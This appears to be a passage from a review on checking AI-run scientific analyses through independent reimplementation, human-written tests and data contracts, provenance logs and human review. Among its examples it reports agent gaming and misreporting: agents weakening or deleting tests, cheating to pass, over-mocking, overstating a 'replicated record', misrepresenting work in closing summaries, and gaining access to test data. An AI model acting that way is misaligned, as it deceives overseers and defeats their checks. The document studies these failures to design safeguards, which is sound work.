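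Rerunning the same model is also a weak check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some wrong answers on a small set of difficult science questions, and that each model mostly repeated its wrong answer from run to run.

Using another company's model for the second analysis helps modestly. For a panel of AI judges that checked product labels for online shops, *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If those figures held for two analyses that were each wrong 5% of the time, both would be wrong 2.8% of the time if the models came from the same family and 1.9% if they came from different families. Switching would therefore remove about a third of the joint failures, at almost no cost.

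It is unclear whether better models will share more mistakes or fewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Their result is more relevant to AI-run analyses because it comes from running code. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026. Strong models do still share some mistakes. In Schwartz's physics project, Claude, GPT and Gemini sometimes all missed the same terms.

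### Claude as the second programmer

Yan and Zhang, who work at the drug company Merck, tested Claude as the second programmer. They used public data on 254 patients from an Alzheimer's trial, for which correct analysis datasets already existed. Claude had to rebuild five of these datasets from the specification. It first wrote a plan listing the source, rule and unclear points for each variable, and a person reviewed the plan before Claude wrote any code.

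The plans identified 11 places where the specification was unclear. On the variables that Yan and Zhang compared, Claude's values matched the correct ones 97.1% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. The mismatches had a few causes. In one dataset, Claude assigned visits to time periods differently from the reference, which changed about 1,100 records. In another, the two versions used different labels for normal, high and low laboratory results. A person can settle hundreds of such mismatches with a single decision, so the number of mismatched records is a poor measure of the time needed to resolve them.

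The work took about 84 minutes, including 46 minutes of human review, plus another 10 to 15 minutes for the difficult variables. People who knew the data estimated that a programmer would need three to five days. Yan and Zhang also describe their own effort as about one day, which would still be 67–80% less than the estimate for a programmer.

One of Claude's programs did not keep the two versions separate. The specification did not include the size below which the analysis combined a trial site with others, so the program read the correct dataset to work out the rule. An automated code review caught this.

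The trial shows that Claude can quickly write a usable second version from a good specification. It doesn't show how many mistakes the comparison would catch, because the datasets were already correct and nobody planted errors in them. The data were also public, so Claude may have been trained on them. If Claude had written both versions, it could have made the same mistake twice. Yan and Zhang acknowledge this and rely on the human reviewer to catch such errors.

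### When both versions are defensible

A second agent run often takes only minutes, so most of the work is in resolving the differences, some of which are harmless. In *SPSS 31.0 Versus GPT-5.5*, Strale, German and colleagues (2026) ran 13 common statistical procedures with the AI model and with SPSS, an established statistics program. Most results were identical, and the few small differences didn't change any conclusions. They came from causes such as when a calculation stops refining its estimate or how it treats tied ranks. A laboratory can avoid investigating such differences by deciding in advance how closely the results must agree.

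Two implementations can also reach different conclusions when neither contains a mistake. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents independently tested six hypotheses about how well a financial market was working, using the same ten years of trading data. They disagreed about as much as human research teams do. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents often reached opposite verdicts on the same hypothesis after making different but defensible choices, such as which other variables to adjust for. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed even between repeated AI analyses with identical settings.

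These agents were given a question to answer without the rules that a clinical trial programmer has for nearly every variable. Without such rules, disagreement between two analyses is a poor sign of error. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 analyses twice, and mistakes cause 5 disagreements while loose instructions cause another 30. If an expert needs half an hour to check each disagreement, they will spend 15 of the 17.5 hours on differences that are not mistakes. Checking those differences may still be worthwhile, because a finding that depends on one arbitrary choice is less reliable than it looks.

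Writing the choices into the specification would prevent most of those 30 disagreements. But both versions would then follow the same choices, so a bad choice would no longer cause a disagreement. For an important result, a laboratory could therefore run two extra versions, one from the full specification to find coding mistakes, and one from the question alone to see whether the result depends on those choices.

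## Tests and data rules written by people for code written by AI

A scientist can turn parts of a specification into tests that run automatically each time the analysis runs. These tests check single steps, so they can catch a fault in the middle of an analysis even when nobody knows the correct final answer. A unit test runs one step on a tiny input whose correct output a person has worked out. A data contract checks the real data before and after a step. A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should.

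### A join with two faults

Suppose a researcher wants to compare average blood glucose under two drugs among patients diagnosed with diabetes in 2025 at three hospitals. One file lists the hospitals' 1,000 diabetes patients, with each patient's drug and diagnosis date. Another holds 3,000 glucose results, three per patient, with a column for the unit. An AI agent has to join the two files by patient number.

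Forty patients registered twice, so the patient file has 1,040 rows. The join pairs each of their results with both records and produces 3,120 rows, which gives these patients double weight. The third hospital, which supplied 600 of the results, reports glucose in mmol/L while the others use mg/dL, so its numbers are 18 times smaller. If the true average is 126 mg/dL everywhere and the agent ignores the unit column, that hospital's results average 7 and the overall average drops to 102, which doesn't look wrong because it is a plausible glucose level.

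A unit test for the first fault needs only two patients, with results of 100 and 200, and lists the second patient twice. The average should be 150, but code that counts the second patient twice gives 167.

A data contract works on the real files instead. *Formalizing ETLT and ELTL Design Patterns and Proposing Enhanced Variants* (2025) recommends hard rules that keep bad data out of an analysis entirely. In its example from sustainability reporting, an error such as a negative energy reading got through to financial dashboards and delayed regulatory filings by weeks. For the patient data, four lines of Python are enough:

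```
assert patients["patient_id"].is_unique
assert len(joined) == len(raw_labs)
assert joined["drug"].notna().all()
assert joined["glucose_mg_dl"].between(20, 1000).all()
```

The first line stops the analysis because of the 40 duplicates. The second requires one joined row per laboratory result, so it fails when the join produces 3,120 rows. The third requires every result to match a patient with a recorded drug. The fourth fails on the third hospital's values, since 7 is far below 20. A full contract would also specify column types, for example by requiring patient numbers to be stored as text so that 0042 does not become 42 and fail to match.

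Checking only the row count can miss errors. If the join also dropped 120 results that matched no patient, the total would be back at exactly 3,000. *Beyond Reproducible Research* (2026) gives an example of two three-row tables with no matching country names. One common type of join still returns the expected three rows, but one column is empty.

Limits also have to suit the data. The system in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) warns when a step makes a table at least 500% longer, so it would miss the fault here, which lengthens the patient table by only 4%. The system's contracts can also require an unchanged row count, which would catch the fault, but somebody has to know that the count should stay the same. The glucose range works because the two units differ by a factor of 18. Many body weights are plausible in both kilograms and pounds, so for weight, comparing typical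 values across hospitals would work better.

### Relations that must hold

Software engineers call tests of relations "metamorphic testing", a method that dates from 1998. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), its main advantage is that once a person defines a relation, a computer can test it on any number of inputs without needing the correct outputs.

For the patient analysis, the researcher could require that:

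- shuffling the rows of both files leaves the result unchanged;
- converting one hospital's values to the other unit, along with their unit labels, leaves the result unchanged;
- reporting the final averages in mmol/L instead of mg/dL divides them by 18 and does not change which drug did better.

The first test shuffles the rows, which can expose a fault that the data contract can miss. Suppose the agent removes duplicates by keeping each patient's first record. All four lines of the contract might then pass, but if a patient's two records list different drugs, the result depends on the order of the file. The second test fails if the code ignores the unit column.

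A relation can also be wrong, and the test then rejects correct code. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) says the method's perennial weakness is where the relations come from, because people usually guess them or mine them from examples. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) cites a study of nine software systems in which ChatGPT proposed innovative relations, but experts still had to validate them.

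### A fault that passes every rule

Now suppose the agent selects patients who visited a hospital in 2025 instead of those diagnosed that year. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* lists this confusion among typical silent failures. The group now includes people who have had diabetes for decades, but no patient appears twice, the row counts agree, every value is in range, and shuffling or converting the data doesn't change the result.

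Adding a rule that every selected patient must have a diagnosis date in 2025 would catch this. Someone who has the distinction between diagnosis dates and visit dates in mind can easily write that rule. An agent that has missed the distinction would write a rule about visit dates, and its own code would pass.

Measurements show the same weakness. Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR that checks an agent's operations against the data, for example by rejecting a join with no matching condition. Wrong transformations occurred in 3.7% of RADAR's delivered answers, compared with 12.4% for the DS-STAR agent, but errors of scope and selection were almost as common, at 15.6% compared with 17.6%. RADAR also searches the files differently, so the checks don't explain all of the improvement. When Yan and colleagues switched off only the checks, silent errors rose from 289 to 377, which suggests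 that the checks had been preventing about a quarter of them. The checks were general rules built into the system, and someone who knew the study could have added more specific ones.

### Why it matters who writes the test

A test consists of an input and an expected result, and language models are much better at writing the input. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 faulty AI-written programs whose faults were hard to expose. AI-written tests triggered the fault in about a third of the programs but detected it in only 1–2%, mainly because the expected results were wrong. An agent that sees code computing an average from 3,120 rows may use that average as the expected result without checking it.

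In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models' programs scored up to 40% higher than on the true tests when the models also wrote both the test inputs and the expected results. When the models wrote only the inputs and correct programs produced the expected results, the scores were at most 5% too high.

Writing the tests first helps somewhat. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that AI-written tests caught 14% of faults when the model wrote them after the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them before any code. This study and the one by Hamidi and colleagues used small or older models on short programming tasks, so the rates are probably too low for models in late 2026. Still, if a model misreads the request, writing the tests first cannot correct that.

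A specification, meaning a written statement of what the code should do, makes a much bigger difference. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had Claude write tests for small programs that contained 30 bugs. The tests caught all 30 when the specification was a list of rules, and 27 when it was a paragraph with the same content. When Claude planned its tests carefully but had no specification, they caught 2. With the list of rules, the tests wrongly rejected none of the correct programs, compared with 33% when Claude had only a general instruction to test unusual inputs.

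Some of this gap came from the experiment's design, because the requests deliberately left out the unusual cases. On algorithm problems with complete descriptions, the rules made no difference. Real requests to agents also leave out a lot, so the finding is still useful. In this experiment, people supplied the expectations and Claude wrote the test code, so the expert does not have to program. For the patient data, the expectations would be sentences such as "one row per laboratory result" and "diagnosed in 2025".

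The strongest evidence in favor of AI-written tests comes from *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker* (Leith, 2026). Leith compared tests that Claude wrote while building a real program with human-written tests from two large projects, the web framework Django and the data-analysis library Pandas. For each test, Leith undid the code change that came with it and checked whether the test then failed, as it should. Claude's tests failed 96.6% of the time, compared with 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for Pandas.

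Recent models are therefore good at writing tests that detect changes in code. But the measure used here is whether a test can tell new code from old, and the new code may be wrong. If an agent wrongly selects patients by visit date, a test that checks for this selection could score very well, and it would fail if someone later corrected the code.

Tests based on the code are still worth having, because they find problems that tests based on the requirements miss. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 test 25 AI-built applications, starting either from the written requirements or from the code. Of 169 likely bugs, 56 were found only by starting from the requirements, 43 only by starting from the code, and 70 both ways. Tests based on the requirements mostly found cases where the application didn't do what it was supposed to, while tests based on the code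 more often found failures on malformed input. An AI reviewer judged whether the bugs were real, and people checked only 25 of them.

### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the tests can also weaken them, for example by lowering the glucose limit from 20 to 0 so that the third hospital passes. This seems uncommon in ordinary work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the tasks asked for new tests. None of them marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's version of the tests passed when the original tests failed. But one agent in Zhang's study deleted a test it could not convert.

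Agents can also write tests that are too easy. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' changes to test files add mocks, which are simplified stand-ins for real components, compared with 26% of non-agent changes. In the patient example, a test that used a mock laboratory file with tidy patient numbers and a single unit would miss both faults.

It is safest for people to write the tests and data rules before the agent starts and to store them where the agent can read and run them but not change them. Someone then runs the original copy on the finished code. The agent can report a rule that seems wrong, but a person decides whether to change it. Reed and colleagues similarly recommend freezing the measures that an agent is trying to improve, so that the agent cannot exploit them.

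*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) tested this division of labor on 500 real software problems. Its agents solved 94.3% of the problems with human-written tests and 68.0% when they had to write their own. The researchers also used the human-written tests to judge whether solutions were correct, which inflates the first figure. They found that an agent had cheated to pass in seven of 800 runs with human-written tests.

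An agent can also satisfy a rule in a harmful way without editing the rule. If it deletes the third hospital's 600 results, every remaining glucose value may be in range. The second line of the contract therefore compares the joined table with the raw laboratory file instead of the agent's cleaned version. This check fails if the 600 rows are missing.

### How many data faults automatic rules catch

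In *PrismaDV*, Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026) measured how well software can write data rules by itself. They made 1,500 pairs, each consisting of a data-processing task and a corrupted batch of data. The corruption broke the task in 673 pairs and was harmless in the other 827.

| How the rules were written | Harmful batches stopped | Safe batches wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| By Deequ, an Amazon tool, from a data sample | 560 (83%) | 693 (84%) |
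| By GPT-5, from the data, the code and two examples | 614 (91%) | 636 (77%) |
| By PrismaDV, which uses GPT-5 to analyze the data and code in several steps | 368 (55%) | 112 (14%) |

Deequ's rules stopped safe batches as often as harmful ones, so an alarm did not help tell them apart. Engineers are supposed to edit Deequ's suggested rules before using them. PrismaDV's alarms were right about three times in four, but its rules missed 45% of the harmful batches. PrismaDV infers what the data should look like from the code that uses it, so in an AI-run analysis its rules would repeat any misunderstanding in the agent's code. The tasks were AI-generated and the faults were planted. The comparison did not include rules written by experts, so it is unclear how many more faults those would catch.

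The closest evidence for scientific software comes from *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), in which an agent worked out properties that 100 popular Python packages should have and tested whether they did. Manual review found that 56% of its bug reports were valid, and the researchers reported one of the bugs to NumPy, a numerical library used in much scientific code. The 56% figure does not measure how many bugs the agent missed.

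AI-written tests are also useful once someone has found an error. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. The AI had seen a description of each bug and its fix, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well AI-written tests find unknown bugs. But it suggests that when an expert notices that an analysis used the wrong patient group, an agent can write a test to catch that mistake if it recurs.

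### What 85 stopped errors can mean

A large number of caught errors can give readers too much reassurance. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a team of 30 AI agents that turns finished results into a paper, with automatic checks each time one agent passes work to another. In five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors and raised 8 false alarms. The largest group of errors concerned layout, such as figure text too small to read. Others included citations that pointed to no reference and forms with missing fields.

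Two people then audited five finished papers, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single Claude Code agent. They checked 618 numbers and found one wrong, in a paper by the single agent. Most of the other errors were claims broader than the study's evidence supported. For example, one paper made a claim about "linear classifiers" after testing only one kind. On the two tasks that both systems completed, each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, although ScientistCrew generated about ninety times as much text while producing its papers.

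Four papers are too few to rank the systems. But the 85 stopped errors clearly cannot be counted as 85 scientific mistakes avoided, since many were cosmetic and the single agent produced papers of similar accuracy without these checks. The number check only recalculates each number from the study's results, so if those results came from the wrong patient group, every number would still pass.

### When the rules pay for themselves

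Han and colleagues cite two older studies of writing tests first, which added 16% to development time in one and up to 35% in the other. One of the studies, on teams at IBM and Microsoft, also found up to 90% fewer defects for the same amount of code. For an analysis that takes 40 hours by hand, writing tests first would add 6 to 14 hours, which is hard to justify if the analysis will be run only once.

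A few data rules take much less expert time. Typing the four lines for the patient data takes minutes, but the researcher also has to find out which units each hospital uses and whether a patient can have two records. Suppose this takes two hours in all, and the rules then replace 20 minutes of manual inspection per run. If they raise a false alarm in 14% of runs, as PrismaDV's rules did on safe data, and each alarm takes half an hour to resolve, false alarms take an average of about 4 minutes per run. The net saving is 16 minutes per run, so the rules save the two hours spent on them after eight runs. That takes eight months if the data arrive monthly and just over a week if they arrive daily.

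For a one-off analysis, two hours of work would save only 20 minutes, and the researcher could instead look at the row counts and each hospital's values. Writing the rules is slightly more worthwhile than this comparison implies. An agent may run a one-off analysis many times while fixing its code, and rules about unique keys and row counts carry over to the next project with few changes. The analysis also needed much of the two hours' work anyway, since nobody can interpret a glucose result without knowing its unit.

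## Whether records of what the agent did make review faster

Tests and data rules will reveal that an agent selected the wrong patients only if someone thought to write a rule about it. Otherwise, a reviewer has to find the line of code that made the selection. A good record of the analysis, called its provenance, can make that search much shorter. It may shorten the whole review less, because someone who knows the study still has to judge whether the line is right.

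### What a usable record holds

With a usable record, a reviewer can rerun the analysis and see how each result arose. That takes eight kinds of information.

| Part of the record | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Data versions and fingerprints | Whether the agent read the file the scientist meant |
| Code versions | Which version of the program produced a given table |
| Software environment | Whether an updated package explains a changed result |
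| Settings | Which thresholds, filters and options applied |
| Random seeds | Whether a rerun should give identical numbers |
| Every command and its output | Whether a step ran and what came out of it |
| Discarded attempts | How many analyses the agent tried before the one it reported |
| Human approvals | Who accepted which choice, and what they had seen by then |

A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single glucose value in the file changes the fingerprint, even if the file's name and date stay the same. A random seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, so using the same seed normally reproduces them.

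Discarded attempts are easy to leave out of a record, but they can change what a result means. Reed and colleagues describe an agent that spent 21 hours calibrating and tuning a magnetic resonance spectrometer. Its best run measured a frequency to within 0.97 Hz, and the agent claimed this as a replicated record. A separate audit recalculated the scores of all 34 scored runs from the raw data and rejected the claim. The best run was one of ten with identical settings, and their median uncertainty was 1.47 Hz. The audit could not have found this if the agent had saved only its best run.

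### Why a notebook can mislead

Many scientists work in notebooks such as Jupyter, which mix text, blocks of code and the output of each block. A person or an agent can run the blocks in any order, and the values stay in memory until the session restarts. A saved notebook can therefore show code next to results that the code did not produce.

Suppose an agent uses a notebook for the spot-counting task. The first block sets the minimum spot size to 12 voxels, and the second counts the spots. The agent runs both, then changes the 12 to 5 and reruns only the first block. The saved notebook now shows a minimum of 5 directly above a count made with 12. Other mistakes are just as hard to see. If the agent deletes a block, later blocks can still use its values. If it runs a unit conversion twice, it multiplies the glucose values by 18 twice.

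Jupyter numbers blocks of code in the order they ran, so gaps or jumps in the numbering are a warning that the code and saved results may not match. Restarting the session, running every block from top to bottom and saving that version makes them match, but doesn't restore the history. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for long research projects, points out that a single large notebook does not by itself show how one finding fed into later ones or which negative results changed the project's direction.

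### From a number in the text to a line of code

Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, describe a program called data-to-paper that guided ChatGPT models from a dataset to a finished paper in about an hour. The models are long out of date, but the program's way of linking numbers to code is still a good example. Suppose one of its papers, based on a health survey, reports that smokers had 1.35 times the odds of diabetes. A reader can trace the number like this:

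1. The 1.35 in the text links to a note with its formula, exp(0.30), and an explanation that this converts a regression coefficient into an odds ratio.
2. The 0.30 in the note links to a cell in one of the paper's tables.
3. The table links to the output file that supplied its values.
4. The output file links to the lines of code that wrote it.

From there, the reader can follow the code back to the survey file it loads. A stored fingerprint would confirm that the file has not changed since.

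Data-to-paper gives every number in the analysis output a label and prompts the model to link each number it writes to the matching label. It then checks the links and sends the text back if any are missing or wrong.

Links show where a number came from, but the analysis behind it can still be wrong. Ifargan and colleagues checked ten papers that the system wrote before they added the links, each on a research goal it had chosen itself. The tables matched the analysis output in all ten, but two papers had fundamental errors. One drew conclusions that went beyond its analysis, and the other used a faulty analysis. In both papers, links would have led the reader to the right code but would not have revealed the error.

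Searching the agent's files for each reported number is a poor way to check a paper that has no links. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numerical claims in 18 AI-written papers, taken from a benchmark in which most papers had failed an integrity check. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A search for the value alone would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

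Their own program also checks whether the text around a number points to the right source. People who traced the same claims agreed with 78 of the 85 it certified. But it certified only about 23% of all claims, and most of the others were also traceable. At these rates, a person checking a paper with 100 numbers would still have to trace about 77, and about 2 of the 23 certified numbers would be wrong. An AI model given the same evidence confirmed more of the correct numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Linking numbers to their sources while the analysis runs is therefore better than reconstructing the links afterwards.

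### Standards and rules for agents

The World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, W3C PROV, describes how data came about in terms of entities (such as files), activities (such as running a program) and agents (the people or software responsible). *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents by adding each prompt and response, the model and its settings, the tools the agent ran and the decisions it made. Once a programmer adds one line of code to a tool, the system automatically records that tool's inputs and outputs.

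One demonstration of recording an agent's decisions uses a planned system for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an AI agent chooses the control settings for each layer. Each decision affects the next, so one mistake can spread through thousands of layers. An engineer can use the record to trace a bad layer back to the decision and sensor data behind it, or to find everything that depended on a faulty sensor reading. The second kind of search could save a laboratory a lot of work. For example, if one hospital's glucose file turned out to be faulty, researchers would need to redo only the results that used it.

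In October 2026, Reed and colleagues published ten principles for using agents in experimental physics, several of which concern records. The agent must record its inputs and assumptions in a standard format, along with the source of each claim, such as the literature, the researcher, a measurement or a simulation. A standard format does not guarantee that the numbers are real, and the principles also require them to come from code that ran, not from the model's arithmetic.

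Reed and colleagues' software, PhysKit, archives every run in an agent's project with the exact code, settings, input data and software environment. For the final report, the agent recalculates important values from the stored files instead of copying them. In their experience, PhysKit can substantially reduce the effort of auditing an agent's work, but they have not yet measured by how much. They also found that checking even well-documented work takes considerable time and expertise, and that checking has generally replaced the technical work as the slowest part of their projects.

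### The log and the agent's own account

A complete log is often too long to read. Queen and colleagues describe scientists facing millions of lines of logs and code before making a decision. Reviewers may be tempted to read the agent's closing message instead.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' closing messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions, which averaged about 61 actions each. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. They left out just as much in sessions that later needed human correction, so reviewers can't use the amount of detail to spot those sessions. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its closing message tended to describe the plan instead of what the agent had done.

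False statements in an agent's summary are a more serious problem than omissions, which are unavoidable. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 user reports, about 10% of its collection, of agents misrepresenting what they had done. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. People mostly post about agents when something goes wrong, so these figures do not show how often agents misrepresent their work.

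AI can compare an agent's claims with the log, but it may be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge claims that simple matching rules could not settle. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 66, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how many claims were false. A stronger model might do better, but a laboratory should check some of its verdicts by hand before relying on them.

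How far a reviewer can trust an entry also depends on who or what wrote it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates records made automatically by the surrounding software from later inferences by a person or model and from the agent's reports about itself. It rates the agent's own reports, including its stated reasoning, as the weakest of the three. None of the logging systems it reviewed is reported to protect the log against later changes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, concludes that none of the record-keeping methods it covers forces an agent to leave a complete and faithful record.

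A laboratory can reduce these risks by having the software that runs the agent write the log and store it where the agent cannot change it. The scientist then reads a short summary in which every claim links to a log entry. For the glucose analysis, a one-page summary might link the statement "selected patients diagnosed in 2025" to the command that selected them. The agent can write this summary because a reader who follows the link would see that the command filters on visit dates instead of diagnosis dates. The scientist can still consult the full log when something looks wrong.

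### How analysts use these records

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 analysts at a large software company check AI-written analyses. The analyses came from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early tool now of historical interest, and most contained an error. The analysts could see the AI's explanation, its code, and the data before, during and after each analysis.

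The analysts began 41 of their 52 checks by working out what the AI had done. When they suspected a problem but had not yet confirmed it, they turned to the data in 17 of 31 cases. In most of the others, they kept examining the AI's steps.

The analysts used data tables to follow the AI's steps in 41 of the 52 checks, and used the code or explanation to understand the data in 13. In one task, the AI had to list the top-rated Nivea products but missed a separate brand called "Nivea Men". An analyst noticed this while looking through the data, but the code would not have looked wrong to someone who did not know the brand existed.

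Reading the AI's steps also misled two analysts. One was checking how many products bought in November had been returned. The AI had counted units returned instead of different products. The analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, then accepted the result because it matched. A reviewer can avoid this by writing down a rough estimate from the question and the raw data before reading what the agent did.

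All 22 analysts had the same records, so the study cannot show whether having them made checking faster.

### How much time records save

The closest measurement comes from checking court documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a company asks a court to order payment of a debt, usually because the debtor has not responded. A reviewer has to check several legal requirements against about 55 pages of files. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that recommends a decision on each requirement and links it to quotes or tables in the files. A program first confirms that each quote or table appears there.

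In a randomized experiment, 66 law students worked with or without the assistant. Those who had it spent about 37 seconds on each requirement instead of 49, and their average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher. Review time fell by 24% to 34% on five of the seven requirements. The savings on the other two, 7% and 18%, were not statistically significant. Errors fell by about half or more on three requirements, including confirming the debtor's last known address.

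Links saved the most time on requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact. They saved less on tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning. If the same holds for data analysis, links will help a reviewer find the patient filter much faster but will do little to help them decide whether it is the right one.

The students who worked without links also worked without AI, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the citations. Worledge and colleagues cite better evidence from an earlier experiment with 206 law students. Having AI highlight passages in legal complaints cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This supports giving scientists a summary with links into the record instead of a summary alone.

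Suppose a scientist needs five minutes to trace each of a paper's 40 numbers by hand, or one minute with links, and judging the methods takes four hours either way. The links cut the review from 7 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours 40 minutes, or by 36%. If judging the methods takes 16 hours, the links shorten the review by only 14%.

The closest test in science of whether records speed up review is by Queen and colleagues. Their DiscoveryAgent system saves a checkpoint of every query, with its results and code, and a separate AI "audit agent" answers scientists' questions about the whole record. Scientists working with the audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists reviewing by hand, and the share of their reported problems that matched errors planted by the researchers was nine times as high. The scientists reviewing by hand had only the paper and code, so the gain could come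 from the fuller record, the AI that searched it, or both. Neither figure measures how long the reviews took.

Records can also save time after someone finds an error. In one DiscoveryAgent project, audit agents found that the system had gained access to the test data while developing a model, which could make the model look better than it was. Queen and colleagues identified the round when this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access and reran only the affected research.

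## Which errors human reviewers catch and which they miss

A reviewer with a good record of the analysis can find the line of code that selected the wrong patients, but still has to notice that it is wrong. The oldest measurements of how well people notice errors come from journal peer review, a related setting in which a reviewer judges a finished paper.

### Planted errors in medical papers

Two decades ago, the medical journal *BMJ* gave 607 of its reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors planted in it (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*). The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33% of the nine planted. The best AI reviewer in Litvak's test caught 71 of 100 planted errors, though in different papers and with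 different errors.

Of the nine errors, reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

Some of the reviewers were trained between the first and second papers, either at a workshop or with a self-taught package. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the trial, shows that the two trained groups then found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, while the untrained group found 2.13. Six months later the advantage had disappeared. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies on training reviewers and concluded only that training may slightly improve error detection.

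These counts may understate what reviewers notice. Greenhalgh, a professor who reviewed a paper for a study of this kind, wrote one quick paragraph about a fatal flaw and stopped there, and suspects that many others did the same. This probably explains some of the unreported errors. But the *BMJ* reviewers who did not reject a paper listed fewer errors than those who did, and stopping at a fatal flaw does not explain their omissions.

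Reviewers also miss errors that were not inserted to test them. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials.

Specific questions seem to help reviewers more than general training. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a trial each used an online tool to check one manuscript for eight important items that a trial report should contain, and for whether the main outcome had changed. On average, these newcomers judged 6.39 of the nine points correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers. The newcomers had also completed a short training module, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

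### Teams with the code and data

Someone checking an AI-run analysis usually has the code and data as well as the written result. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which researchers also had all three. The 288 researchers were randomly assigned to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published social-science paper, look for coding errors and propose two further tests of the findings.

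Human-only teams worked without AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the paper, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 (94%) | 32 (91%) | 13 (37%) |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
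| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims. The human-only teams reported 56 major errors, the AI-assisted teams 26 and the AI-led teams 8. Some teams found far more than others, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the difference between human-only and AI-assisted teams is statistically significant, even after adjusting for the event, the software and the team members' seniority.

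The organizers had chosen papers with coding errors they already knew about, and the average team missed about 85% of those errors. Yet nearly all the human-only teams reproduced the published numbers. Reproducing a result is therefore a poor test of whether the code is right, since rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty output.

AI-assisted teams matched human-only teams in the number of data preparation errors they found, such as incorrect merges and badly defined variables. They found fewer regression errors, such as control variables that did not match the article, and fewer copying mistakes, such as a missing minus sign. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own. To find errors like these, a reviewer has to compare the code or its output with the article, and teams that relied on ChatGPT's explanations may have done that less often. They may also have checked less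 carefully because they trusted the AI.

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked alone on 54 papers. It got 93.4% of 221 tasks right and completed every task for 78.0% of the papers. The 37% rate for AI-led teams is therefore out of date. That study tested reproduction and not error detection, so it is unknown whether people working with a current model would still find fewer major errors than people working alone.

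One study found that seeing the published answer can make a check less reliable. Ten of its tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and Claude Code recognized this every time. When it also had the published paper, it recognized this in only 63% of cases, because it tended to take the expected number from the paper.

### One scientist and a team of agents

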